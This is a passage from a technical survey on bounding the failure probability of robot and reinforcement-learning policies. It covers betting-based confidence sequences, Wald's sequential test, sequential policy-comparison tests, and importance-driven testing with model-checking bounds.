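At look $i$ the tester computes an ordinary interval with error probability $\delta_i$, where the $\delta_i$ sum to $\delta$. All the intervals then hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For example, if $\delta = 0.05$ is split equally among ten looks at 100, 200, …, 1,000 runs, each look gets $\delta_i = 0.005$. If there are no failures in the 1,000 runs, the final upper bound is 0.0053, compared with 0.0030 for a single look.

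If testing has no planned end, the list of looks is infinite and the shares have to shrink. They can be proportional to $1/i^2$, with $\delta_i = 6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, or halve each time, with $\delta_i = \delta/2^i$. The looks can be evenly spaced, say every 100 runs, or come at 100, 200, 400 runs and so on. The table gives the upper bound after 12,800 runs without a failure, for $\delta = 0.05$.

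| Looks | Shares | Share left for this look | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 12,800 | All on one look | 0.05 | 0.00023 |
| Doubling | Proportional to $1/i^2$ | 0.00047 | 0.00060 |
| Doubling | Halving | 0.00020 | 0.00067 |
| Every 100 runs | Proportional to $1/i^2$ | 0.0000019 | 0.0010 |
| Every 100 runs | Halving | about $10^{-40}$ | 0.0071 |

In the bottom row, where the shares halve every 100 runs, the bound never falls below 0.0069 even with no failures. The bound is then roughly $\ln(1/\delta_i)/n_i$, and its numerator grows in proportion to the number of runs, just as its denominator does. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the checks are evenly spaced and the shares shrink exponentially, the worst-case width never converges to 0.

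If the $i$-th check gets a share $\delta_i$ of the allowed error probability proportional to $1/i^2$, then $\ln(1/\delta_i)$ grows only like $2 \ln i$. When checks happen every 100 runs, $i$ is proportional to the number of runs $n$, so the worst-case width of the bounds shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. When checks happen each time the number of runs doubles, $i$ is proportional to $\ln n$, so the worst-case width shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln \ln n / n}$, which is the best possible rate.

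The drawback of doubling is that the gaps between looks grow. A tester who has to stop at 12,000 runs can report only the bound of 0.0012 from the look at 6,400.

### A bet against every candidate failure rate

Error spending wastes some of the budget because it adds up the chances of error at different looks as if errors never coincided. A method based on betting avoids this waste and gives a bound after every run. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) explain that a candidate value can safely be excluded if repeated bets against it make a lot of money.

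Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, set up the game as a race between two horses, here "fail" and "succeed". Take a candidate failure probability $q$. An imaginary gambler who doubts it starts with 1 unit of money. Before each run the gambler puts a share $\theta$ of all their money on failure and the rest on success. The odds are those that would be fair if $q$ were correct, so a winning unit returns $1/q$ after a failure and $1/(1-q)$ after a success. The run then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

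$$\frac{\theta}{q} \;\text{ if it fails}, \qquad \frac{1-\theta}{1-q} \;\text{ if it succeeds.}$$

If the true failure probability is $q$, the average factor is

$$q \cdot \frac{\theta}{q} + (1-q) \cdot \frac{1-\theta}{1-q} = \theta + (1 - \theta) = 1,$$

whatever the bet. Nobody can expect to gain or lose in this game.

With $q = 0.02$ and $\theta = 0.01$, for example, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.0102 and each failure halves it. If the policy fails 2% of the time, the expected wealth stays constant. If it fails 1% of the time, the wealth typically doubles about every 220 runs.

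A process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value equal to its present value is a test martingale. The gambler's wealth is one when $q = p$. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a test martingale $W_n$ rarely becomes large:

$$\Pr\Big[\text{there is an } n \text{ with } W_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big] \le \delta .$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits once their wealth reaches $1/\delta$. Quitting cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reached $1/\delta$ with probability greater than $\delta$, that outcome alone would bring the average above 1.

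To get a confidence sequence, the tester plays this game against every $q$ between 0 and 1, using the same test runs for all of them. When the wealth in the game against some $q$ reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta = 0.05$, the tester permanently rejects that $q$. The values of $q$ that remain after $n$ runs form the range $[L_n, U_n]$.

This range can be wrong only if the tester has rejected the true $p$, which requires the game against $p$ to reach $1/\delta$ at some point. The odds in that game are fair, so by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The tester does not have to divide $\delta$ among the infinitely many candidates, because only the game against $p$ can cause an error. The tester also does not have to divide it among looks at the results, because the inequality covers every $n$ at once.

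The range is easy to compute for pass/fail outcomes. Ryu and Bhatt show that if the bets do not depend on $q$, the logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of $q$, so the surviving candidates form an interval. A computer can find its two ends by bisection. The tester can also keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound so far. If these ever cross, either an event of probability at most $\delta$ has occurred or an assumption is false.

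Ville did not apply his result to statistics. Orabona and Jun (2022) report in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* that Robbins and Siegmund built confidence sequences from betting schemes in 1974, and that statisticians then largely neglected the idea for decades while information theorists developed it. The idea is now central, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cite a proof that for any valid confidence sequence, test martingales and Ville's inequality can produce one that is at least as good.

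### Choosing the bets

Every betting rule gives valid bounds, provided the gambler fixes each bet before the run it applies to. Good bets make money faster when $q$ is wrong and so give tighter bounds. The best constant bet is $\theta = p$, for which the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

per run. Since $p$ is unknown, the gambler has to guess.

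With the extreme guess $\theta = 0$, the gambler bets everything on success. After $n$ runs without a failure, the wealth is $1/(1-q)^n$ and the tester rejects every $q$ above $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, which is exactly the bound for a fixed number of runs without a failure. So until a run fails, the tester can check the results as often as they like without loosening the bound. The first failure reduces the gambler's wealth to zero in every game, so the bound reached before it stays valid but can never improve.

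A more robust gambler learns from the results. Ryu and Bhatt discuss a rule in which, after $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the gambler puts a fraction $\theta = (k + ½)/(n + 1)$ of the money on the next run failing. This fraction is close to the observed failure rate, but the added ½ keeps it above zero even when no run has failed.

The gambler can also divide the initial unit among many constant bets and let each portion grow or shrink separately. The total is still a test martingale, because an average of fair games is fair. If $w(\theta)$ is the density with which the gambler spreads the money over the bets, the total wealth after $k$ failures in $n$ runs is

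$$W_n(q) = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{\theta}{q}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-\theta}{1-q}\right)^{n-k} w(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. It is often equivalent to learning. For example, the rule with the added ½ produces exactly the same wealth as a mixture with a Beta(½, ½) density.

### What a clean record is worth

For a policy that should rarely fail, a natural choice is the Beta(1, $b$) density, $w(\theta) = b(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. With $b = 1$ it spreads the money evenly over all bets. The average bet is $1/(b+1)$, so a larger $b$ moves the money towards small $\theta$.

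If no run has failed, $k = 0$ and the integral is simple:

$$W_n(q) = \frac{1}{(1-q)^n} \int_0^1 b\,(1-\theta)^{b-1+n}\, d\theta = \frac{1}{(1-q)^n} \cdot \frac{b}{b+n} .$$

Setting this equal to $1/\delta$ and solving for $q$ gives the upper bound

$$U_n = 1 - \left(\frac{\delta\, b}{b+n}\right)^{1/n} .$$

It differs from the fixed-size bound only in the factor $b/(b+n)$, which acts like a reduction of the error budget. For $\delta = 0.05$:

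| Clean runs | $b = 1$ | $b = 1{,}000$ | Fixed number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0037 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.00054 | 0.00030 |

If no run fails, bringing the bound down to 0.001 takes 2,995 runs with a fixed plan, about 4,740 with $b = 1{,}000$, and about 12,400 with $b = 1$. The last two require more runs but let the tester stop at any time and continue after a failure.

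The ranking of the two mixtures reverses when there are failures. The next table gives the upper bound after 1,000 runs, computed from the count at that point. The third row is for a gambler who splits the initial money equally between the two mixtures.

| | No failures | 3 failures | 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | 0.0099 | 0.0164 | 0.080 |
| $b = 1{,}000$ | 0.0037 | 0.0112 | 0.130 |
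| Half on each | 0.0044 | 0.0121 | 0.082 |
| Fixed number of runs, one-sided | 0.0030 | 0.0077 | 0.063 |

With $b = 1{,}000$ most of the money is on bets near 0.001, and these lose heavily when 5% of runs fail.

The tester has to choose $b$ before testing. Each sequence can be wrong with probability 0.05, so someone who computes both and reports the lower bound can be wrong with probability up to 0.10. Allowing more values of $b$ raises this limit. Ryu and Bhatt consider the limiting case, a gambler who picks the best constant bet after seeing all the results. If that gambler's wealth were a martingale, it would give intervals that hold at every $n$ simultaneously and are about as narrow as Hoeffding's, which the law of the iterated logarithm rules out.

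A tester who is unsure can split the starting wealth between the two mixtures before the test, as in the third row. The wealth is then always at least half of what the better mixture alone would give, so the bound is never much looser. Results from simulation or an earlier version of the policy can also guide the choice of $b$, as long as they are separate from the runs in the test.

### Stitched sequences and the log log n term

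The mixtures above pay for their flexibility with a term in $\ln n$. For the mixture with both parameters equal to ½, Ryu and Bhatt find that when both failures and successes keep accumulating, a simplified outer version of the interval has a width of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta) + \ln n}{n}} .$$

The best possible rate for a confidence sequence has $\ln \ln n$ in place of $\ln n$, because $\hat p_n$ differs from $p$ by an amount of that order infinitely often.

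Stitching reaches this rate by combining error spending with betting. The tester divides the runs into stretches, each ending at twice the run count of the one before, and gives each stretch a share of the error budget, as with doubling looks. Each stretch gets its own game, with bets suited to sample sizes of that order, and Ville's inequality makes the bound valid at every run within the stretch. Stitching thus keeps the rate of doubling looks without the gaps between them. Orabona and Jun reach the same rate with a mixture that spreads the money over the bets differently.

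For practical numbers of runs, which method is tighter depends more on the constants in the formula than on the rate, because $\ln \ln n$ rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 between $n = 1{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. A stitched version of Hoeffding's interval also has the same weakness near $p = 0$ as the original. When Kueffner and colleagues compared methods on benchmark models, a Beta mixture needed on average 1.5 times as many samples as the best method for each model, and stitched Hoeffding sequences needed 2.2 times as many.

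Betting also works when each run produces a score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task completed. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method for this case, using bets that adapt to how much the scores vary and can differ between candidate means. Shekhar and Ramdas derived a limit on how fast any valid confidence sequence can narrow for a given distribution in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023). Betting confidence sequences come within a factor of two of this limit, apart from a logarithmic term.

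To state that limit, they measure how many runs a sequence needs on average to become narrower than a given width. They could not simply compare widths, because for any typical sequence there is another that is narrower at some sample sizes and wider at others, as with $b = 1$ and $b = 1{,}000$.

### Wald's test for a single threshold

Often the tester only needs to decide whether the policy is good enough, not find a range for its failure probability. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such decisions in the 1940s. It requires two failure probabilities, one clearly unacceptable and one clearly good, for example 0.001 and 0.0001. The tester also sets limits, such as 0.05 each, on the probability of accepting a policy at the first value and of rejecting one at the second.

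In betting terms, the gambler plays against $q = 0.001$ and always bets $\theta = 0.0001$. The wealth after $k$ failures in $n$ runs is

$$W_n = \left(\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n-k} ,$$

which is the ratio of the probabilities of the results under the two values. The tester accepts the policy when $W_n$ reaches 20, rejects it when $W_n$ falls to 1/20, and otherwise does another run.

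Ville's inequality covers both errors. If $p = 0.001$, the game is fair and the wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05. If $p$ is higher, the gambler loses money on average, so a wrong acceptance is no more likely. If $p = 0.0001$, then $1/W_n$ is a test martingale, and it too reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05. (Wald's own thresholds, 19 and 1/19, come from an approximation and stop slightly earlier.)

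A policy with no failures passes after 3,327 runs. Each failure divides the wealth by ten, which takes another 2,557 clean runs to recover. Two failures within about the first 1,790 runs lead to rejection, which happens a little over half the time for a policy with $p = 0.001$.

If $p = 0.0001$, the test takes about 4,200 runs on average. A fixed plan with the same error limits needs 6,290 runs and allows two failures. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average at either of the two values.

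That optimality does not extend to values in between. At $p \approx 0.0004$ the wealth tends neither up nor down, so testing can last much longer, and either verdict is possible. The result is also less informative than a confidence sequence. A pass shows that $p < 0.001$ at the stated error level, but gives no lower bound on $p$ and no estimate of how far below the threshold it lies.

### Sequential tests for comparing robot policies

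Robotics researchers have used these ideas mainly to decide which of two policies is better. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this called STEP. The evaluator chooses an error limit and a maximum number of runs per policy, then runs both policies in parallel and checks the results after every pair of runs.

STEP divides the allowed probability of a false positive evenly among the planned checks. Before testing begins, a program calculates how likely each possible pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It uses these probabilities, rather than a simple sum of the errors, to choose the largest set of counts at which the evaluator may stop without exceeding the total allowed up to that check. In the paper's simulations, Barnard's test, a standard fixed-size comparison, exceeded the false-positive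 limit when results were checked after every pair of trials.

The first three rows of the table are real robot experiments and the rest are simulations.

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Runs planned per policy | Runs until STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
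| Carrot on plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on towel, Octo-Base and Octo-Small | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket, same two policies | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, same two policies | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

STEP took 392 runs per policy in total on the last three tasks. Two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578, so STEP saved more than 160 runs per policy, or up to 32%. The test that needed 554 is a betting test, which has the advantage of remaining valid without any maximum number of runs. Every method still needs many runs to detect small differences. Confirming a gap like the one between Octo and OpenVLA would require allowing up to about 500 runs per policy.

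*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) extends sequential comparison to partial scores with a test called N-SCORE. If the two policies score $r_0$ and $r_1$ in a pair of runs, the test multiplies the wealth by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $\xi$ is a bet between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. The evaluator declares the second policy better when the wealth reaches 1 divided by the error limit.

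On five simulated manipulation tasks, N-SCORE used 598 runs, 70% fewer than the 2,000 planned, while STEP, which can use only success or failure, needed 1,280. On five real-robot tasks with 500 planned runs, N-SCORE used 286 and STEP 376. Most of this gain comes from the finer scores, since a test based on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's general betting method needed 604 simulated runs and 260 real ones when given the same scores. On success or failure alone, STEP needed the fewest runs. Comparing scores also doesn't establish which policy is more likely to fail, because a policy can make more progress on average and still fail more often.

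The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies by running N-SCORE on every pair. When the test decides one pair, the procedure passes that pair's share of the error budget to the undecided pairs, and it directs new runs to policies in those pairs.

On four policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials, this took about half as many runs as an equal Bonferroni split of the budget. The saving varies widely. In synthetic tests with up to 5,000 runs per policy, AnyRank needed 1,554 runs instead of 1,683 to rank five policies, and 3,259 instead of 5,191 to rank ten.

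All three studies compare policies, and none of their tests bounds a single policy's failure probability. In the spoon task, STEP needed 36 runs per policy to find the better of the two, but the better one still failed in 61% of its 500 runs.

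## Choosing which states to test when the environment model is known

A tester with an exact model of the environment can bound a policy's failure probability by querying the policy in selected states, without waiting for failures.

The simplest approach is to query the policy in every state it can reach. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, does this, as Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. It follows the policy's actions from the initial state until no new states appear, and Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain. The result is exact, but it is available only at the end, and some policies are slow to query. When Gross and colleagues tested language models this way, a small reasoning model took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and did not finish a stock-trading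 task within the five-hour limit.

Many of these queries may be unnecessary, because in some states the policy has no choice to make. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model a children's board game with about 22,500 states, in which the player makes a decision only when the die shows a basket. A policy's answer could therefore matter in only roughly 3,000 states. Even when the policy has a choice, it often makes little difference. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjecture that only a small subset of a policy's decisions improves on a simple default action. However, a few decisions can determine whether a policy is safe. One of Gross's policy networks chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a data set and still violated its safety requirement.

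Pouget and colleagues rank a policy's decisions statistically, by running the policy and slightly altered versions of it, so their ranking has no guarantee. Pranger and colleagues later worked on importance-driven testing, which computes the ranking from the environment model and maintains guaranteed bounds on the policy's failure probability throughout testing.

### The testing loop

For every state $s$, the method keeps $L(s)$ and $U(s)$, the lowest and highest failure probabilities from $s$ that are consistent with the policy's answers so far. Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions still possible in $s$, initially all of them. Each round has five steps.

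1. **Compute the bounds.** For $L$, assume that the policy takes the best action in every untested state, and for $U$ the worst:

$$L(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s'), \qquad U(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s').$$

Value iteration, a standard algorithm, solves these equations. It sets both numbers to 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly recomputes the numbers for every other state from those of its neighbours. After $k$ sweeps, the numbers are the lowest and highest probabilities of failing within $k$ steps.

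2. **Sort the states.** If the tester can accept a failure probability of at most $c$, a state is safe when $U(s) \le c$ and failing when $L(s) > c$. Other states remain undecided.

3. **Check whether to stop.** Testing ends when $U(s) - L(s)$ is below a chosen tolerance in every state, or when the tester runs out of queries.

4. **Rank the states.** Let $L(s,a)$ be the failure probability if the policy takes action $a$ in $s$ and the best possible actions in untested states afterwards. The rank of $s$ is the largest difference that the choice of action makes to it:

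$$R(s) = \max_{a} L(s,a) - \min_{a} L(s,a).$$

5. **Query and restrict.** The tester queries the policy in the $m$ highest-ranked states and deletes from the model every action that the policy did not choose there.

The loop bounds the failure probability from every state, not only the usual start state. For any distribution of start states, the failure probability lies between the averages of $L(s)$ and $U(s)$ over that distribution. A tester can therefore change the start distribution without querying the policy again.

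### Why the bounds never loosen

Let $A'(s)$ be the actions left in $s$ after a round of queries, and let $L_k$ and $L'_k$ be the lower bounds after $k$ sweeps with the old and new actions. Both start from the same values, so $L'_0 = L_0$. Suppose that $L'_k(s) \ge L_k(s)$ in every state. Then

$$L'_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A'(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L'_k(s') \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A'(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L_k(s') \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L_k(s') = L_{k+1}(s).$$

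The first inequality holds because no term in the sum has become smaller. The second holds because removing actions cannot lower the minimum. By induction, the new lower bound is at least as high as the old one after any number of sweeps, and so also in the limit. Replacing the minimum with a maximum and reversing the inequalities proves that the upper bound never rises.

The policy's true failure probability always lies between $L(s)$ and $U(s)$, because the tester never deletes the policy's own action. Each round fixes the action in at least one more state, and the number of states is finite, so eventually every state has one action left and $L(s) = U(s)$.

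When runs have a step limit, value iteration lets the imaginary best or worst policy take different actions in the same state at different times, which a policy without memory cannot do. The bounds may therefore be somewhat wider than necessary, but they still hold. Without a step limit, policies without memory can reach both extremes.

### Which state to query first

Suppose a run leads from the start to state $s_1$ with probability 0.9 and to $s_2$ with probability 0.1. In each of these states the policy has two actions. In $s_1$ they fail with probability 0.01 and 0.2, and in $s_2$ with probability 0.1 and 0.6. Before any query, the bounds at the start are

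$$L = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.019, \qquad U = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.24 .$$

The rank of $s_1$ is $0.2 - 0.01 = 0.19$ and the rank of $s_2$ is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so the method queries $s_2$ first. If the policy takes the safer action there, the upper bound at the start falls to 0.19. If it also takes the safer action in $s_1$, both bounds equal 0.019.

This order is wrong for someone who cares only about runs from the start, because a query in $s_2$ narrows the range at the start by $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, whichever action the policy takes, while a query in $s_1$ narrows it by $0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.171$. The table assumes safer actions throughout.

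| States queried | Bounds at the start | Widest gap in any state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 to 0.24 | 0.5, in $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ only | 0.019 to 0.19 | 0.19, in $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ only | 0.019 to 0.069 | 0.5, in $s_2$ |
| Both | 0.019 | 0 |

The last column explains the published ranking. Pranger and colleagues want a verdict for every state, as if a run could begin anywhere, and their loop stops only when the widest gap is small. By that measure, $s_2$ is the better first query, even though few runs from the start reach it. Their selection of test cases, which they call optimal, is not optimal for a tester with one particular start distribution.

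Such a tester could multiply each rank by the probability of reaching the state. In this example that gives 0.171 for $s_1$ and 0.05 for $s_2$, which are the exact reductions in width. In a larger model, the probability of reaching a state depends on policy choices that the tester has not yet observed, so the tester would have to estimate it. A bad estimate would waste queries but could not make the bounds wrong, because the proof above holds for any order of queries.

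The ranking uses only the lower bound on failure probability, so testing spreads outwards from discovered faults. Suppose that in a third state, $s_3$, the policy can either move to $s_2$ or take a detour that fails with probability 0.1. While $s_2$ is untested, its lower bound is also 0.1, so the choice in $s_3$ seems not to matter and $s_3$ has rank 0. If a query then shows that the policy takes the riskier action in $s_2$, the lower bound there rises to 0.6 and the rank of $s_3$ becomes 0.5. The next round queries $s_3$ to find out whether the policy moves to $s_2$. Pranger and colleagues suggest using this in debugging, since the known unsafe region grows around a hazard until it includes every state from which the policy runs into that hazard.

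Without a step limit, the two bounds are equal once every rank is 0, even though the ranking is based on best cases. If every rank is 0, then $L(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s')$ for every remaining action, not only the best one. No policy fails within 0 steps with probability above $L$, and by the same equation, if no policy fails within $k$ steps with probability above $L$, none does within $k+1$ steps. So even the worst policy fails with probability at most $L(s)$, and the two bounds are equal.

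States with ranks close to 0 are less safe to skip than states with rank 0, because small risks can add up over a run. If a run has 200 steps and the policy can take an avoidable risk of 0.001 at each, every rank is at most 0.001, but the upper bound is about 0.18. A tester who skips low-ranked states should therefore still check the gap between the bounds before stopping.

### Errors in the computation itself

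The bounds are certain only if value iteration has computed them correctly. With a limit of $n$ steps, $n$ sweeps compute them exactly, apart from rounding. Without a limit, the values increase towards the exact bounds but may never reach them. $L$ is then slightly too low but still valid, whereas an upper bound that is too low is wrong.

Many tools stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold, but the remaining error can exceed that threshold. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) show a five-state model where value iteration stops at 0.42 with a threshold of 0.05, although the true maximum is 0.5.

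The error can be much larger when a run lasts long. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, finishes safely with probability 0.009, and otherwise stays where it is. Its failure probability is 0.1. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one sweep and 0.00199 after two. These differ by less than 0.001, so with that threshold it stops there, and its supposed upper bound is fifty times too low. At the more usual threshold of $10^{-6}$, the result is still too low by about 0.0001, a hundred times the threshold.

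Interval iteration solves this by running a second computation that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value lies between the two, and the algorithm stops when they are close enough. For the slow robot, the distance between them shrinks by 1% per sweep, so reducing it to $10^{-6}$ takes 1,375 sweeps. If the robot could choose to wait in place forever without risk, the value 1 would satisfy the equation for $U$, and the upper computation would stay at 1. Tools therefore collapse such loops first. Hartmanns and Kaminski's own method avoids this step. It runs ordinary value iteration, raises the results slightly to guess an upper bound, and checks the guess with further sweeps. If these sweeps lower every value, the guess is a valid upper bound.

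Programming mistakes and rounding are also risks. According to Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, the published pseudocode of one sound method had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models. Their version of interval iteration runs about as fast as existing tools and has a machine-checked proof that covers everything from the mathematics to the rounding of individual numbers.

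Pranger and colleagues used value iteration without a step limit in two of the experiments below, so whether those bounds are certain depends on the stopping rule in their model checker, Tempest.

### Experiments with a gridworld and a drone

The smallest experiment uses a gridworld of 7 by 7 cells. The agent can face four ways, which makes 196 states. It has to reach a goal without touching lava, and the tiles around the lava are slippery. An agent that tries to move forward on a slippery tile succeeds a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways or diagonally. The requirement is that the agent has no chance of entering the lava ($c = 0$).

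Pranger and colleagues trained one policy from a single fixed start and another from random starts. They queried up to ten states per round and skipped states with ranks close to 0. For the first policy, they needed five rounds and 33 queries to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. For the second, they needed one round to prove the policy safe in every state where safety was possible.

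They compared this method with two baselines. One computed the same bounds but chose states at random, and on average it had to query the first policy in almost every state. The other had no model and ran the policy for ten steps from random states. It found only a few of the failing states and could not prove any state safe.

In the drone task, which had 25,517 states, a drone had to reach a goal in gusty wind without hitting a building or leaving the area. The requirement allowed a failure probability of 5%. The five policies came from earlier work by Badings and colleagues, who computed each one to be safe at a particular wind level. Each round used 500 queries. The last row gives the number of states from which the policy broke the requirement although another policy could have met it.

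| Wind level | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with ranking (seconds) | 269 | 320 | 1,264 | 1,383 | 2,422 |
| Time with random choice of states (seconds) | 1,793 | 2,227 | 2,570 | 2,844 | 4,016 |
| States with avoidable violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 775 |

Ranking made testing almost seven times faster in light wind but only 1.7 times faster in the strongest wind. A likely reason is that the action matters in more states when the wind is strong, so fewer can be skipped.

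With 50,000 queries, random runs of the same policies produced 613 failed tests at wind level 0.75, where the model checker found only 15 avoidable violations. A failed run from a state does not mean that the policy breaks the requirement there, because the failure may be one of the 5% that the requirement allows or may have been unavoidable from that state.

Queries took up little of the running time in both experiments. In the gridworld, querying the policy in almost every state took 0.41 seconds of the random baseline's 25.6. For the drone, queries took 0.02 seconds out of about 270. With a policy this fast, a tester who wants only the final answer could query every state first and analyse the resulting Markov chain once, instead of recomputing the bounds every round. Choosing queries carefully saves the most time when each query is slow, as with the language model that needed about 15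 minutes per state.

The loop can bound expected reward instead of failure probability. Pranger and colleagues tried this on a 426-state map of part of Barcelona, where the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps and obey the one-way streets. The method needed to query the policy only at crossings. It found several crossings where one policy took a wrong turn, and after nine rounds it proved another policy optimal from every state.

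### Skiing, and what clustering gives up

The largest test used a publicly available policy for the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, each defined by the skier's position, tilt and speed. The policy had to avoid all trees and poles for 200 steps. Because so many states ranked highly, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar ones into clusters averaging between 25 and 150 states and tested a random 20% of each cluster.

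Each test was a short run of the policy from the chosen state. The method marked a whole cluster as failing if any run in it failed, and as safe if none did. It then treated all states in the cluster as settled and recomputed the bounds for the rest of the model.

Testing in clusters of 25 needed up to five times fewer tests than testing states individually, and reduced the total time from 127 to 86 minutes. Larger clusters were less efficient because one failure ruled out many good states and required more testing around them. The results suggest that the policy avoids collisions unless it starts too close to an obstacle.

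Neither bound is guaranteed to hold after clustering. A cluster marked as safe can contain a state where the policy crashes. If five of a cluster's 25 states are tested, a single bad state goes untested with probability 80%, and two bad states both go untested with probability 63%. The method then counts them as safe, so the upper bound on failure can be too low. A cluster marked as failing can contain good states, which can make the lower bound too high. If the environment is random, the short runs add another source of error, since a state with a small chance of failure will usually pass.

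A random sample supports statistical inference about the share of bad states in a cluster. But the policy's failure probability can differ greatly from that share, because runs may pass through one bad state far more often than through all the others combined.

The tester can use clusters without losing the guarantee by letting them decide only where to query, and by deleting actions only in states where it has queried the policy. The proof then applies unchanged. Untested states keep their worst-case assumption, so the bounds narrow more slowly than they would if each cluster's verdict were applied to all its states.

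### Policies that choose at random

Importance-driven testing assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Many trained policies draw an action from a distribution, and treating them as deterministic can give a completely wrong answer. Gross and Spieker (2024) demonstrate this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* with a policy for a climbing game in which the player must dodge falling objects. The probability of an eventual collision was 0 when they kept only the most probable action in each state, but 1 when they used the policy's real action probabilities. The climb had no length limit, so even a rare bad move could eventually lead to a collision.

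Gross and Spieker handle such policies by averaging over the actions. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the Markov chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a) .$$

A random policy visits more states than a deterministic one, so the analysis takes longer. In the climbing game, switching to a random policy raised the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In a game of avoiding two moving obstacles, it raised the number of states from 625 to 15,625, although the collision probability was 0.84 for both policies.

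Pranger and colleagues left random policies to future work, but the same averaging would work in their loop. After querying a state, the tester would replace all its actions with one mixed action that has the transition probabilities above. An average always lies between the minimum and the maximum, so the bounds could only tighten, and they would meet once every state had its mixed action.

This requires access to the policy's action probabilities. The software that Gross and colleagues used for language models did not provide these probabilities, so they had to fix the random seeds. Gross's 2026 work also covers only deterministic policies. A tester who sees only the chosen actions can estimate their probabilities by repeating each query, but the bounds are then statistical.

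### What else the method requires

The policy must also have no memory. If its action depends on earlier observations, each state has to include the policy's memory, which can greatly increase the number of states.

The number of states must be finite and fairly small because every round recomputes the bounds for the whole model. The skiing model took about two hours on a desktop computer without clustering, and adding one variable with ten possible values would make the model ten times larger. Continuous quantities such as exact positions need a finite abstraction first.

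Early upper bounds can be very loose, because in most environments some policy almost always fails. In the obstacle game, the worst policy collides with probability 1, compared with 0.84 for the trained policy. The upper bound therefore starts at 1 and can stay close to 1 until the tester has queried the states where a bad action would do the most damage.

Finally, how accurate the model must be depends on the verdict. To prove that a state has a failure probability of exactly 0, as in the gridworld, the tester only has to show that no sequence of possible transitions leads from it to a failure under the policy. Errors in the transition probabilities do not affect this proof, as long as the model includes every transition that can occur. With the drone's 5% limit, however, a small error in the modelled wind could lead the tester to classify a safe state as failing.

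## Computing bounds when transition probabilities are known only as ranges

Testers rarely know an environment's transition probabilities exactly. An engineer may know only that a manoeuvre ends in a near miss between 3% and 10% of the time. Such ranges usually come from samples, or from grouping many real states into one. Correct ranges are enough to compute bounds on a policy's failure probability. If the probability that every range is correct is at least $1-\delta$, the bounds also hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

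### Interval MDPs and interval Markov chains

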